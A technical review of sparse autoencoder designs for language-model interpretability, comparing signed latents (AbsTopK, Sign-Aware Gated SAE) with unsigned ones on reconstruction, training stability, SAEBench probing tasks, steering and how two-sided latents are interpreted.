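In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) set the encoder biases to control how often each latent fires, rather than learning them from the loss. They call this bias adaptation. They divide the latents into equal groups and give each group a target frequency, so that the SAE has room for both common and rare features. The first group's target might be 10% of inputs and the second's 5%, halving with each group. Gradient descent trains only the weights and the decoder bias.

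The biases all start at zero. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm looks at each latent's recent pre-activations and does one of three things:

- If the latent fired more often than its target, the algorithm lowers the bias by a small fraction of the latent's largest recent pre-activation, but never below −1.
- If the latent fired on fewer than one input in a million, the algorithm raises the bias by a small fraction of the average largest pre-activation among the active latents in its group, but never above 0.
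- Otherwise, it leaves the bias unchanged.

Under this rule, zero is in effect a percentile of a latent's scores. A latent meets a 10% target when at least 90% of its scores are zero or below, whatever those scores mean. The target is a maximum, so a latent in the 10% group that fires on only 0.1% of inputs keeps its bias.

Bias adaptation can also revive dead latents because it doesn't rely on gradients. If the decoder bias equals the mean of the data, the latent's scores before the encoder bias average zero, so some must be positive unless all are exactly zero. Raising the encoder bias to 0 then makes the latent fire again. The trained decoder bias may differ from the mean, so this usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

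The limits on the bias also affect the two constructions above. With an upper limit of 0, a positive encoder bias can't supply offsets, although the decoder bias still could. An always-active latent would also exceed any target, so the algorithm would keep lowering its bias. The lower limit of −1 is for features more common than the highest target, such as the one present on 80% of tokens. Without it, the algorithm would lower the bias of a latent representing such a feature until the latent stopped firing. Chen and colleagues report that several latents in their language-model experiments learned features more common than the highest target.

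Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of bias adaptation finds every monosemantic feature when the data follow their statistical model and certain conditions hold. In that model, each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown feature directions, and there may be more features than dimensions. They describe the proof as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. They also tested the grouped algorithm on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose true features are unknown. It reached about the same balance of sparsity and reconstruction error as TopK, and its features were more consistent across random starts. Consistency is a weaker result than recovery because two runs can learn the same wrong features.

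The guarantee covers only features with non-negative coefficients. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the opposite direction would often lead to "a totally different or even contradictory concept". In their model, the opposite direction is a separate feature whether its concept is unrelated or contradictory. A sparse axis with two meaningful sides would therefore have to be represented as two features pointing in opposite directions.

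Bias adaptation would need a second adjustable number to work for signed latents. Raising a single bias makes positive scores more common and negative ones rarer, so it can't control how often each sign fires separately. In the tied form of Wieciech and colleagues' gate, the threshold distance could control how often the latent fires overall, and the shift could control how its activations divide between the two signs.

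## Do signed SAEs perform better in experiments?

Three groups have trained both signed and unsigned SAEs on activations from real models, and their results conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, reconstructed activations better than TopK, but Nelson and colleagues found that it reconstructed them worse. Wieciech and colleagues found that their Sign-Aware Gated SAE did better than an ordinary Gated SAE in some parts of the model and worse in others.

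| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues | Wieciech and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed design | AbsTopK | AbsTopK | Sign-Aware Gated SAE |
| Unsigned designs | TopK, JumpReLU | TopK | Gated SAE |
| Latents per activation dimension | 16 | 5.3 | 8 and 16 |
| Active latents, as a share of dimensions | About 10% | About 5% | About 3% in the main comparison |
| Activation vectors seen in training | 123 million | 512 million | 58 million |
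| Measure against dead latents | None mentioned | Auxiliary loss | Reinitialising them every 12,500 steps |

Zhu and colleagues used two layers from each of their four models, with k ranging from 51 for Pythia-70M to 256 for Qwen3-4B. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 latents and k = 40, both on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, the last layer, and on image patches from DINOv2. Wieciech and colleagues stored activations from a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B and trained all their SAEs on the same stored data. They covered the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of each model, six sites in total, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

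A signed SAE has more capacity than an unsigned SAE of the same width and L0, because each active latent also has a choice of sign, which adds one bit. With 40 active latents, the signed SAE has about 2⁴⁰ times as many possible combinations, roughly as many as an unsigned SAE of twice the width. Even before training, AbsTopK therefore has an advantage over a TopK SAE with the same number of latents.

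### Reconstruction error

Zhu and colleagues measured the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation vector, at five values of k for each model. AbsTopK had the lowest error at most of these values and usually the highest loss recovered, though they plot the results without giving a table of values. The comparison with TopK is more informative than the one with JumpReLU, because they varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand. If they did this after training, they tested the JumpReLU SAEs at settings the SAEs were not trained for.

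Nelson and colleagues got the opposite result on both of their models. AbsTopK's mean squared error was about 7% higher than TopK's on Pythia-160M (0.177 compared with 0.166) and about 8% higher on DINOv2 (0.235 compared with 0.217). When they inserted the SAEs into Pythia-160M, the model's cross-entropy loss was 4.004 with AbsTopK and 3.974 with TopK, so AbsTopK also preserved slightly less of the model's ability to predict text.

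AbsTopK did much better than TopK on their synthetic data. They generated 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, drew a coefficient for each from a normal distribution centred on zero, and kept the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. Every feature was therefore two-sided, with a negative coefficient half the time. The error fell from 0.447 with TopK to 0.318 with AbsTopK. In a harder version, where the directions formed clusters, it fell from 0.357 to 0.303. These reductions, 29% and 15%, are smaller than the 30 to 40% given in their text.

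The synthetic result is weak evidence about language models, because an unsigned SAE needs 8,192 latents to represent 4,096 two-sided features and the TopK SAE had only 4,096. The contrast with the real activations is more useful, because AbsTopK should have outperformed TopK there too if most features in Pythia-160M were two-sided in this way.

It's less clear why AbsTopK would do worse than TopK rather than just match it. One possibility is that AbsTopK can select latents with strong negative interference, which TopK ignores. If interference gives the latent for a one-sided feature a score of −3, AbsTopK may select it over a latent with a score of 2 whose feature is actually present.

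### Half the latents, but few of them dead

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether a signed SAE with 16,384 latents could match an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768. They also compared it with a Gated SAE of the same width, which is the better test of whether keeping the sign helps. The table gives the signed SAE's value minus the Gated SAE's at an L0 of 64, averaged over three seeds. The signed SAE did better where the difference is positive for R² or negative for the dead fraction.

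| Site | R², against twice the width | Dead fraction, against twice the width | R², against equal width | Dead fraction, against equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
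| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed SAE reconstructed better at both MLP outputs, slightly worse at both attention outputs, and about equally well in the residual stream. Its dead fraction was 0.35 to 0.82 lower than that of the wider Gated SAE at every site.

The same pattern holds at other levels of sparsity. At the two MLP outputs and in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, the half-width signed SAE's average R² was at least as high as the wider Gated SAE's at every L0 that both designs covered. At the attention outputs, the Gated SAE's average R² exceeded the signed SAE's at higher L0, by up to 0.011 on Pythia-1B and 0.025 on SmolLM3-3B.

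Loss recovered is informative only at the MLP outputs. In the residual stream, nearly every SAE scores close to 1. At the attention output of SmolLM3-3B, replacing the activations with zeros raises the language model's loss by only 0.037, so noise dominates the measure. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, the signed SAE reached a loss recovered of 0.75 with about 50 active latents, while the wider Gated SAE needed about 59. At the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, the signed SAE reached 0.68 with about 68 active latents, and the Gated SAE needed about 77.

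Matching a Gated SAE of twice the width is weak evidence that each signed latent can replace two unsigned ones, because the extra width gave the Gated SAE almost no benefit. Subtracting one R² column of the table from the other shows that doubling the width raised R² by at most about 0.001 at any site, and lowered it by 0.009 at the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B. An unsigned SAE with 16,384 latents would therefore also have roughly matched the wider one.

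The extra width helped so little because many latents were dead. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the wide Gated SAE's latents were dead, compared with about 48% of the narrow one's, so each had about 8,500 live latents. The signed SAE had almost no dead latents there, which left it with over 16,000 live ones. Its better reconstruction may come from having about twice as many live latents, and a Gated SAE with a better way of reviving dead latents might reconstruct as well.

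The residual stream results support this explanation. In Pythia-1B, the two narrow SAEs had nearly the same dead fraction, and their R² differed by only 0.0001. In SmolLM3-3B, the signed SAE had more dead latents than the narrow Gated SAE and reconstructed slightly worse. At both attention outputs, however, the signed SAE had far fewer dead latents but a lower R², so having more live latents evidently doesn't always improve reconstruction.

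AbsTopK, the second signed design Wieciech and colleagues included, had almost no dead latents at the MLP outputs and in the residual stream. But at the attention output of Pythia-1B, half of its latents were dead with k = 64, and 72.5% were dead with k = 16. Keeping the negative side lets a latent activate with either sign, but its absolute value must still be among the k largest.

At full width, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE was prone to the training collapse described earlier. In the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, its squared error rose as high as 6.0 and its R² fell as low as −4.3, meaning its error was over five times that of always guessing the mean. The half-width version's R² never fell below 0.985 there. Width probably doesn't explain the difference, since earlier half-width runs that didn't reset the thresholds of dead latents were also unstable.

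The Gated SAE also trained badly in places, so the unsigned baseline in this study was not particularly strong. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, as the sparsity penalty increased, L0 fell to about 14 and then rose again to about 20 in all three seeds of the full-width version, when it should have fallen steadily.

### Why AbsTopK wins in one study and loses in another

The value of k is unlikely to explain why Zhu and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues disagree. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 768-dimensional activations. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small at k = 10, 30, 50, 60 and 76, values on both sides of the k = 40 that Nelson and colleagues used. They report an advantage for AbsTopK at most sparsity levels.

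The difference in dictionary width doesn't seem to explain the conflicting results. The main argument for signed latents is that they save space in the dictionary, which should matter most when latents are scarce. AbsTopK should therefore have had a larger advantage in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, who used about a third as many latents per dimension as Zhu and colleagues, but it did worse than the alternative.

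The experiments also used different models and layers. Zhu and colleagues used middle layers of each network, while Nelson and colleagues used the last layer of Pythia-160M, where activations are closer to a prediction of the next token. If two-sided features were more common in the middle layers, AbsTopK would do better there, but neither group tested the other's layers.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training are responsible, which seems the most plausible explanation. They followed Gao and colleagues' recipe, which includes an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Zhu and colleagues list their optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but no measure against dead latents, and most latents can die without one.

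Dead latents would probably hurt TopK more than AbsTopK. Strongly negative scores keep a TopK latent dead, whereas an AbsTopK latent with the same scores can fire on its negative side and start learning. Without an auxiliary loss, AbsTopK might perform better simply because fewer of its latents are dead, and it would lose that advantage with the loss. This would fit the results of all three groups fairly well, but it is a guess. Zhu and colleagues don't report the dead fractions of their SAEs, and none of the three groups trained AbsTopK and TopK both with and without the auxiliary loss.

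Training length could also matter. Nelson and colleagues trained on about four times as many activation vectors. If AbsTopK learns faster at first but TopK eventually overtakes it, a short run would favour AbsTopK.

Encoder tying, where the encoder reuses the decoder directions, can't explain this disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of encoder for TopK and AbsTopK, and so did Nelson and colleagues. Tying does complicate the results of Wieciech and colleagues, whose AbsTopK SAE had a separate encoder matrix while their Gated and Sign-Aware Gated SAEs reused the decoder directions. They describe such comparisons as tests of whole recipes. Any difference between AbsTopK and the other two could come from the encoder, from the fixed k, or from how each design sets the size of an activation.

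### Stability across training runs

AbsTopK did better when Nelson and colleagues tested whether two training runs produce the same SAE. They trained each design several times with different random seeds and matched the latents of each pair of runs by the similarity of their decoder directions. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched directions. Code overlap is the share of matched latents active in both runs on a given input, out of those active in at least one. Code difference is the distance between the two sets of activations, relative to their average length.

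| Measure | Pythia-160M, TopK | Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary similarity (higher is more stable) | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Code overlap (higher is more stable) | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.524 |
| Code difference (lower is more stable) | 0.492 | 0.212 | 0.442 | 0.424 |

On Pythia-160M, the two runs agreed much more with AbsTopK than with TopK. A latent that fired in one run also fired in the other about 77% of the time, up from about 57%, and the difference between the two runs' activations was less than half as large. On DINOv2, the directions became somewhat more similar, but the codes hardly changed.

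A more stable SAE can be less accurate. Nelson and colleagues also tested AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping directions, and with both the penalty and a multi-step encoder. The multi-step version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs on both models, but also the least similar dictionaries across training runs. The other two AbsTopK versions had the highest errors and the most similar dictionaries. Four designs are too few to establish a trade-off, but AbsTopK may be stable partly because it learns fewer of the details that vary between training runs.

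Stability is still useful because researchers who name a latent may want to find it again after retraining. On Pythia-160M, latents were more likely to reappear with AbsTopK. This is the clearest advantage signed latents have shown over an unsigned baseline with the same safeguards against dead latents. It doesn't show that the recovered latents each have a single meaning, since two runs can both learn a latent that combines the same unrelated features.

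### Probing tasks

Reconstruction and stability don't measure whether a latent is useful to a person studying the model. For that, Zhu and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues used SAEBench, a standard suite of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Several of its tasks use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as a person's profession, from the model's activations or the SAE's latents. Zhu and colleagues used six tasks:

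- Sparse probing gives a probe access to only a few latents. High accuracy means that those few latents are enough to identify the concept.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country that Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.
- Unlearning sets latents related to hazardous biology to negative values, and tests whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps its general ability.
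- Absorption tests whether a latent for a general feature, such as "starts with B", fails to fire on certain words because a more specific latent has taken them over.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether setting some latents to zero can remove a misleading cue that a probe has learned to use.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether setting the latents for one class to zero damages the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

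SCR works as follows. The experimenter trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe can rely on gender. The experimenter then sets the latents most related to gender to zero and tests the same probe on a balanced set of biographies. If A_base is its accuracy before this change, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe that learned profession from unbiased data, the score is

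SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.74 and the unbiased probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the experimenter doesn't retrain the biased probe after the change, so any improvement must come from the latents.

Zhu and colleagues' table of results compares AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on six tasks at each of eight model layers. AbsTopK had the best score outright in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied for the best in one and lost seven. Their claim that it outperformed the other two across the entire suite is therefore slightly too strong.

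| Task | Layers where AbsTopK was best outright, out of 8 | Average lead over TopK |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 8 | 0.06 |
| TPP | 8 | 0.06 |
| Unlearning | 6 | 0.03 |
| Absorption | 6 | 0.02 |
| RAVEL | 6 | 0.02 |
| Sparse probing | 6 | 0.02 |

In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Zhu and colleagues claim only "best or near-best accuracy", which matches the table better.

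Nelson and colleagues ran four SAEBench measures on Pythia-160M, and AbsTopK did worse than TopK on all of them. Its cross-entropy loss was higher, and it scored 0.906 against 0.909 on sparse probing, 0.330 against 0.381 on SCR, and 0.031 against 0.043 on TPP. The sparse probing difference is negligible, as Nelson and colleagues say. The SCR and TPP results contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, in which AbsTopK won at every layer on both tasks.

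### How reliable are SCR and TPP?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench and concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

He first ran each task five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores was noise. He used their standard deviation to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold depends on how many latents the task sets to zero, a number Zhu and colleagues don't specify in their task descriptions. The table below compares his thresholds with the differences between AbsTopK and TopK in the two studies.

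| Task and number of latents set to zero | Smallest reliable difference | Leads in Zhu and colleagues' table above it, out of 8 | Is the difference in Nelson and colleagues' results above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.031 | 8 | Yes (0.051) |
| SCR, 500 | 0.086 | 1 | No |
| TPP, 50 | 0.083 | 1 | No (0.012) |
| TPP, 500 | 0.039 | 6 | No |

These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the noise may differ between SAEs. They suggest that the TPP result of Nelson and colleagues is not, by itself, evidence of a real difference, and that their SCR result may or may not be real.

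Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of Zhu and colleagues. If AbsTopK and TopK were equally good at SCR, AbsTopK would lead at all eight layers by chance only once in 256 times, assuming that the layers are independent. Its lead is therefore probably not due to noise. But higher SCR scores show that AbsTopK is better only if SCR measures the quality of an SAE, and Chanin also found serious problems with SCR as a measure of quality.

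He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. When 500 latents were set to zero, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as though training made the SAEs worse. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs when only 10 latents were set to zero. In another experiment, he trained slightly different versions of one design with three random seeds each. At several common settings of SCR and TPP, a different version scored best with each seed.

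Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. When SCR set many latents to zero, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to get lower scores. According to a later revision of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the audit found that SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The same work reports that SCR and TPP ranked two SAEs for Pythia-70M in opposite order, with one scoring 0.082 higher than the other on SCR but 0.085 lower on TPP.

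The audit doesn't show whether SCR and TPP favour signed or unsigned latents, because its synthetic features had no negative coefficients and none of its SAEs used AbsTopK.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that SCR favours TopK because the metric sets latents to zero. Zero is harder to interpret for a signed latent, and setting one to zero may remove two unrelated features at once. For example, if a latent is positive for female names and negative for legal terms, setting it to zero to remove gender also removes information about lawyers, which a profession probe uses.

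But setting latents to zero can also favour AbsTopK. If a single latent is positive for men and negative for women, setting it to zero removes the whole distinction. An unsigned SAE may need to zero two latents to do the same, and the task limits how many can be zeroed, so AbsTopK could score higher without separating gender from profession any better. Which effect is larger depends on whether the selected latents contain opposites or unrelated features.

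Nelson and colleagues' suggestion therefore can't resolve the disagreement alone. Both groups set latents to zero, yet AbsTopK did better on SCR in one study and worse in the other. Wieciech and colleagues chose not to run SCR or TPP, citing a 2026 audit of the two tasks, and tested the meanings and effects of individual latents directly.

The other SAEBench tasks are more reliable, but they provide weaker evidence for AbsTopK. Sparse probing had a threshold of 0.012 for probes with five latents and 0.035 for probes with one. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK scored 0.02 higher than TopK on this task on average, with differences ranging from −0.04 to +0.06. Nelson and colleagues found a difference of only 0.003. Chanin recommends a newer version of sparse probing that has 113 datasets instead of five, and Wieciech and colleagues plan to use it.

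### Steering against a supervised baseline

SAE researchers often try to steer a language model, which means changing its activations to make it behave differently. Zhu and colleagues steered with SAEs by fixing a chosen latent at a constant value, and compared this with difference-in-means, which adds a direction computed from labelled examples.

They measured the effects with two benchmarks. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score in their table means safer behaviour. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. They used it to check whether steering had damaged the model's general ability.

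| Model and layer | Benchmark | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
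| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK was the best of the three SAEs in every row. Stronger steering usually produces more of the intended change but also more damage elsewhere, so a method can appear better on one benchmark just because the experimenter used a different strength. A difference in strength can't easily explain AbsTopK's lead over the other SAEs, because AbsTopK did better on both benchmarks. The largest differences were on Gemma2-2B, where AbsTopK lost 0.9 and 1.2 points of MMLU while TopK lost 3.1 and 3.7.

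The comparison with difference-in-means is much closer. AbsTopK had a higher HarmBench score at one layer and a lower one at the other three. Its MMLU score was the same at one layer and higher at three, by at most 0.3 points. At both layers of Gemma2-2B, it had slightly less effect on safety and did slightly less damage to MMLU performance, which weaker steering would also produce. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that AbsTopK "matches or even surpasses" the supervised method. "Matches" seems fair, but there is little evidence that AbsTopK surpasses difference-in-means.

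The experiment also provides little evidence about negative activations, because making a model refuse harmful requests requires a change in only one direction, which an unsigned latent can provide. A better test would use positive and negative values of the same latent to steer the model in opposite directions, for example towards refusal and then towards compliance.

These figures come from the October 2025 preprint. The conference version seems to add to them without changing the overall result. Third-party notes on the ICLR paper by Zhu and colleagues list six models instead of four, adding Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steering results in the notes for Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-2B match the preprint's. In a new result for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench score rose from 15.2 to 89.2 with TopK, 91.3 with AbsTopK and 92.4 with difference-in-means.

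## Does a signed latent hold one concept or two?

A latent that fires with both signs might represent a single axis, with a concept on the positive side and its opposite on the negative side. It might instead combine two unrelated concepts, one on each side (sign packing). Or it might have one meaningful side and one noisy side that fires mostly on interference.

| Positive side | Negative side | Polysemantic? |
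|---|---|---|
| "man" | "woman" | Depends on the definition |
| Female names | Legal terms | Yes |
| DNA sequences | Scattered inputs with nothing in common | No, but the negative values mean nothing |

Sign packing makes a latent polysemantic by the usual definition, because the latent responds to unrelated concepts. Noise on one side doesn't make a latent polysemantic, because noise isn't a concept, but it can mislead a researcher who treats the negative activations as meaningful.

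Whether the "man" and "woman" latent is polysemantic depends on what counts as a concept. It has one concept if gender is a single concept, and two if "man" and "woman" are separate concepts. Treating a concept as a set of inputs, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't settle this. In their framework, a latent's activation region contains only the inputs on which its activation is above zero. That works for the ReLU and TopK SAEs they study, but for a signed latent it would group sentences about women, on which the latent is negative, with sentences about the weather, on which it is zero. A second region for negative activations would separate them, but then every two-sided latent would have two concepts by definition.

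A more useful test is whether knowing one side helps a person predict the other. Someone who knows that a latent is positive on "man" could guess fairly reliably that its negative side is "woman", and the phrase "gender of the person mentioned" covers both, so by this test the latent has one concept. No one could guess legal terms from female names, so a latent with those two sides has two concepts.

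The test still relies on human vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite John Hewitt and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that machines have concepts people have no words for, and Nick Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. If these arguments are right, some latents that seem to hold two concepts may represent a single axis that people don't recognise. That is hard to rule out, but a researcher would still need two descriptions for such a latent.

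### Why packing can pay

An SAE with too few latents can use one latent for two features. With signed activations, how well this works depends on how often the features occur together and on the angle between their directions.

Most pairs of rare features seldom occur on the same token. Two independent features that each occur on 0.1% of tokens coincide on about one token in a million. A feature could therefore share a latent with any of thousands of unrelated features, but it has at most a few opposites. Training should usually pair it with an unrelated feature, unless its opposites have better-suited directions.

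Wieciech and colleagues work out the cost of the angle. Let two features have unit directions u and v with cosine c = u · v, where c is zero or negative. They are equally common, have strength 1 and never occur together. One latent with unit direction d has to represent both. When u occurs, the best activation is u · d, which leaves a squared error of 1 − (u · d)². The average error over the two features is

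1 − ½[(u · d)² + (v · d)²]

To find the best d, take one axis along u − v and another along u + v, which is perpendicular to it. In these coordinates u = (p, q) and v = (−p, q), where

p² = (1 − c)/2 and q² = (1 + c)/2

If d = (r, s), the cross terms cancel and the average squared projection is p²r² + q²s². Since c is not positive, p² is at least as large as q², so the best choice is r = 1 and s = 0. The latent points along u − v, with an activation of +p for one feature and −p for the other. The remaining error is

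1 − p² = (1 + c)/2

This is 0 for exact opposites and one half for perpendicular features. (If c were positive, the best direction would be u + v, and both features would activate the latent with the same sign.)

The alternative is to use the latent for one feature and ignore the other. A non-negative latent along u has no error when u occurs and an error of 1 when v occurs, so its average error is always one half.

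| Cosine between the features | Error if they share a signed latent | Error if the latent serves only one |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So packing two perpendicular features into one latent doesn't reduce squared error, and it distorts both features. When u occurs, the latent reconstructs ½u − ½v, which contains only half of u and a negative amount of v, even though v didn't occur. If both features occur at once, their contributions cancel and the latent stays at zero.

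Features with random directions also gain little from sharing a signed latent. In the 2,048-dimensional activations that Wieciech and colleagues used, the most opposed of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about −0.09 with a given feature. Representing both with one latent would remove 9% of the error from ignoring one of them. If unrelated features often share signed latents, either their directions are more opposed than random ones, as in the antipodal pairs of toy models, or something outside this calculation encourages sharing. Other active latents might do so by supplying part of what the shared latent misses, though each adds to L0.

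Wieciech and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't reward pairs that make sense to people. They expect training to pair whichever features are most anticorrelated in the data, which will only occasionally be opposites that a person could name.

### The "man" and "woman" latent

The best-known evidence for a single axis is a latent that Zhu and colleagues found in an AbsTopK SAE. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a man stood by the flower stall" and the same sentence with "woman". The latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in all three pairs they show. Their conference slides identify it as latent 15741, and neither the slides nor the October 2025 paper shows a second latent of this kind.

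Finding a latent with opposite signs on two chosen words is not very surprising, because it could happen by chance. Latent 15741 can't come from the paper's GPT-2 small or Pythia-70M SAEs, which had only about 12,000 and 8,000 latents. That leaves Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, whose SAEs had about 37,000 and 41,000 latents, with 230 and 256 active on each token. If the latents active on two words were independent random sets, the expected number active on both would be k²/H, where k is the number active on each token and H is the total number of latents. That is about 1.4 for Gemma2-2B and 1.6 for Qwen3-4B. Half of those would have opposite signs, so a search for any one pair of words would find an average of 0.7 or 0.8 such latents by chance.

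The real sets are not independent. "Man" and "woman" have a lot in common, so they probably share more latents than this, mostly with the same sign. The calculation only shows that three sentence pairs aren't enough to distinguish a gender axis from a latent that happens to contain two word detectors. If the latent represents gender, it should also be positive on "king", "uncle" and "he", negative on "queen", "aunt" and "she", and near zero on text that has nothing to do with people. Zhu and colleagues report neither check.

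They also left out SAEBench's automated interpretability score, the only part of the benchmark that tests descriptions of latents, because other researchers had questioned its reliability. They cited a 2025 paper by Thomas Heap and colleagues on SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models. The omission was reasonable, but it means that their case for latents with two opposite meanings rests on this one example.

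### What explanation methods do with the negative side

Automated scoring might not have settled whether a signed latent holds one concept or two, because the common methods rely mainly on strong positive activations. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually interpret an SAE latent by looking for a pattern in the examples that activate it most. Cunningham and colleagues' scoring procedure, described earlier, has no values below zero.

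A method that labels latents from their highest-activating examples would describe only the positive side of a signed latent if applied unchanged. In AbsTopK, which concept ends up on that side is arbitrary, so the same latent might be labeled "man" in one training run and "woman" in another. Ranking examples by absolute value would help only if the two sides had similar peak activations. If the positive peak were three times the negative one, the top examples could still all be positive.

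A score can also look good when the description misses a whole side. Suppose that a latent is +1 on a fraction q of tokens, −1 on an equal fraction and 0 elsewhere. An explanation predicts every +1 correctly and predicts 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is

1/√(2(1 − q))

which is about 0.71 when q is small. If the scorer replaces negative activations with zero first, the correlation is a perfect 1.

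Rare behaviours are easy to miss even on one side of zero. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) collected up to 100 examples for each neuron in GPT-2 small that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. For each example, he multiplied the input vector elementwise by the neuron's weights, then grouped examples whose products pointed in similar directions. In one neuron, the main behaviour had almost 50 times as many examples as a second one. A reader of 20 random examples from that neuron would miss the second behaviour about two times in three and would probably conclude that the neuron was monosemantic.

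Foote's 75% rule excludes every negative activation. That matters less for GPT-2's own neurons than for AbsTopK latents. The neurons' activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17 and has no upper limit, while an AbsTopK latent can be as strong on one side as on the other. Foote's grouping could work for signed latents if the experimenter collected examples from each side. It would probably put the two sides in separate groups whether they were opposites, such as "man" and "woman", or unrelated, such as names and legal terms, so someone would still have to judge whether the groups were opposites.

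### How often latents use both signs

Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as two-sided if it fired on at least 32 held-out tokens with each sign and its activations varied enough to calibrate both sides. They also examined the 64 latents with the largest activations at each site in one full-width Sign-Aware Gated SAE. For these latents, they required the weaker side's peak to be at least a third of the stronger side's.

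| Site | Two-sided share, Sign-Aware Gated, full width | Two-sided share, Sign-Aware Gated, half width | Two-sided share, AbsTopK, half width | Two-sided among the 64 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 0.300 | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0 or 1 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 0.077 | 0.141 | 0.902 | 12 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 0.439 | 0.481 | 1.000 | 5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 0.707 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0 or 1 |
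| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 0.162 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 3 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 0.039 | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0 or 1 |

For the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, the share ranges from 0.039 to 0.767. The 32-token requirement is easy to meet, though. With 64 of 16,384 latents active on each token, an average latent fires about 3,900 times in a million tokens, and 32 is less than 1% of that. Some of these latents could have one real side and an occasional stray activation on the other.

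The AbsTopK column is strong evidence that these shares depend on the SAE's design and don't simply describe the language models. AbsTopK and the Sign-Aware Gated SAE received the same activations at nearly the same L0, yet almost every AbsTopK latent was two-sided. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, 94.5% of AbsTopK's live latents also used the two signs fairly evenly (an imbalance score below 0.3), compared with 6.2% for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. The two designs should have given much more similar results if two-sidedness came mainly from the language model's own features. The gap is probably partly because each Sign-Aware Gated latent can learn to close one of its sides, whereas AbsTopK ranks every latent by absolute value.

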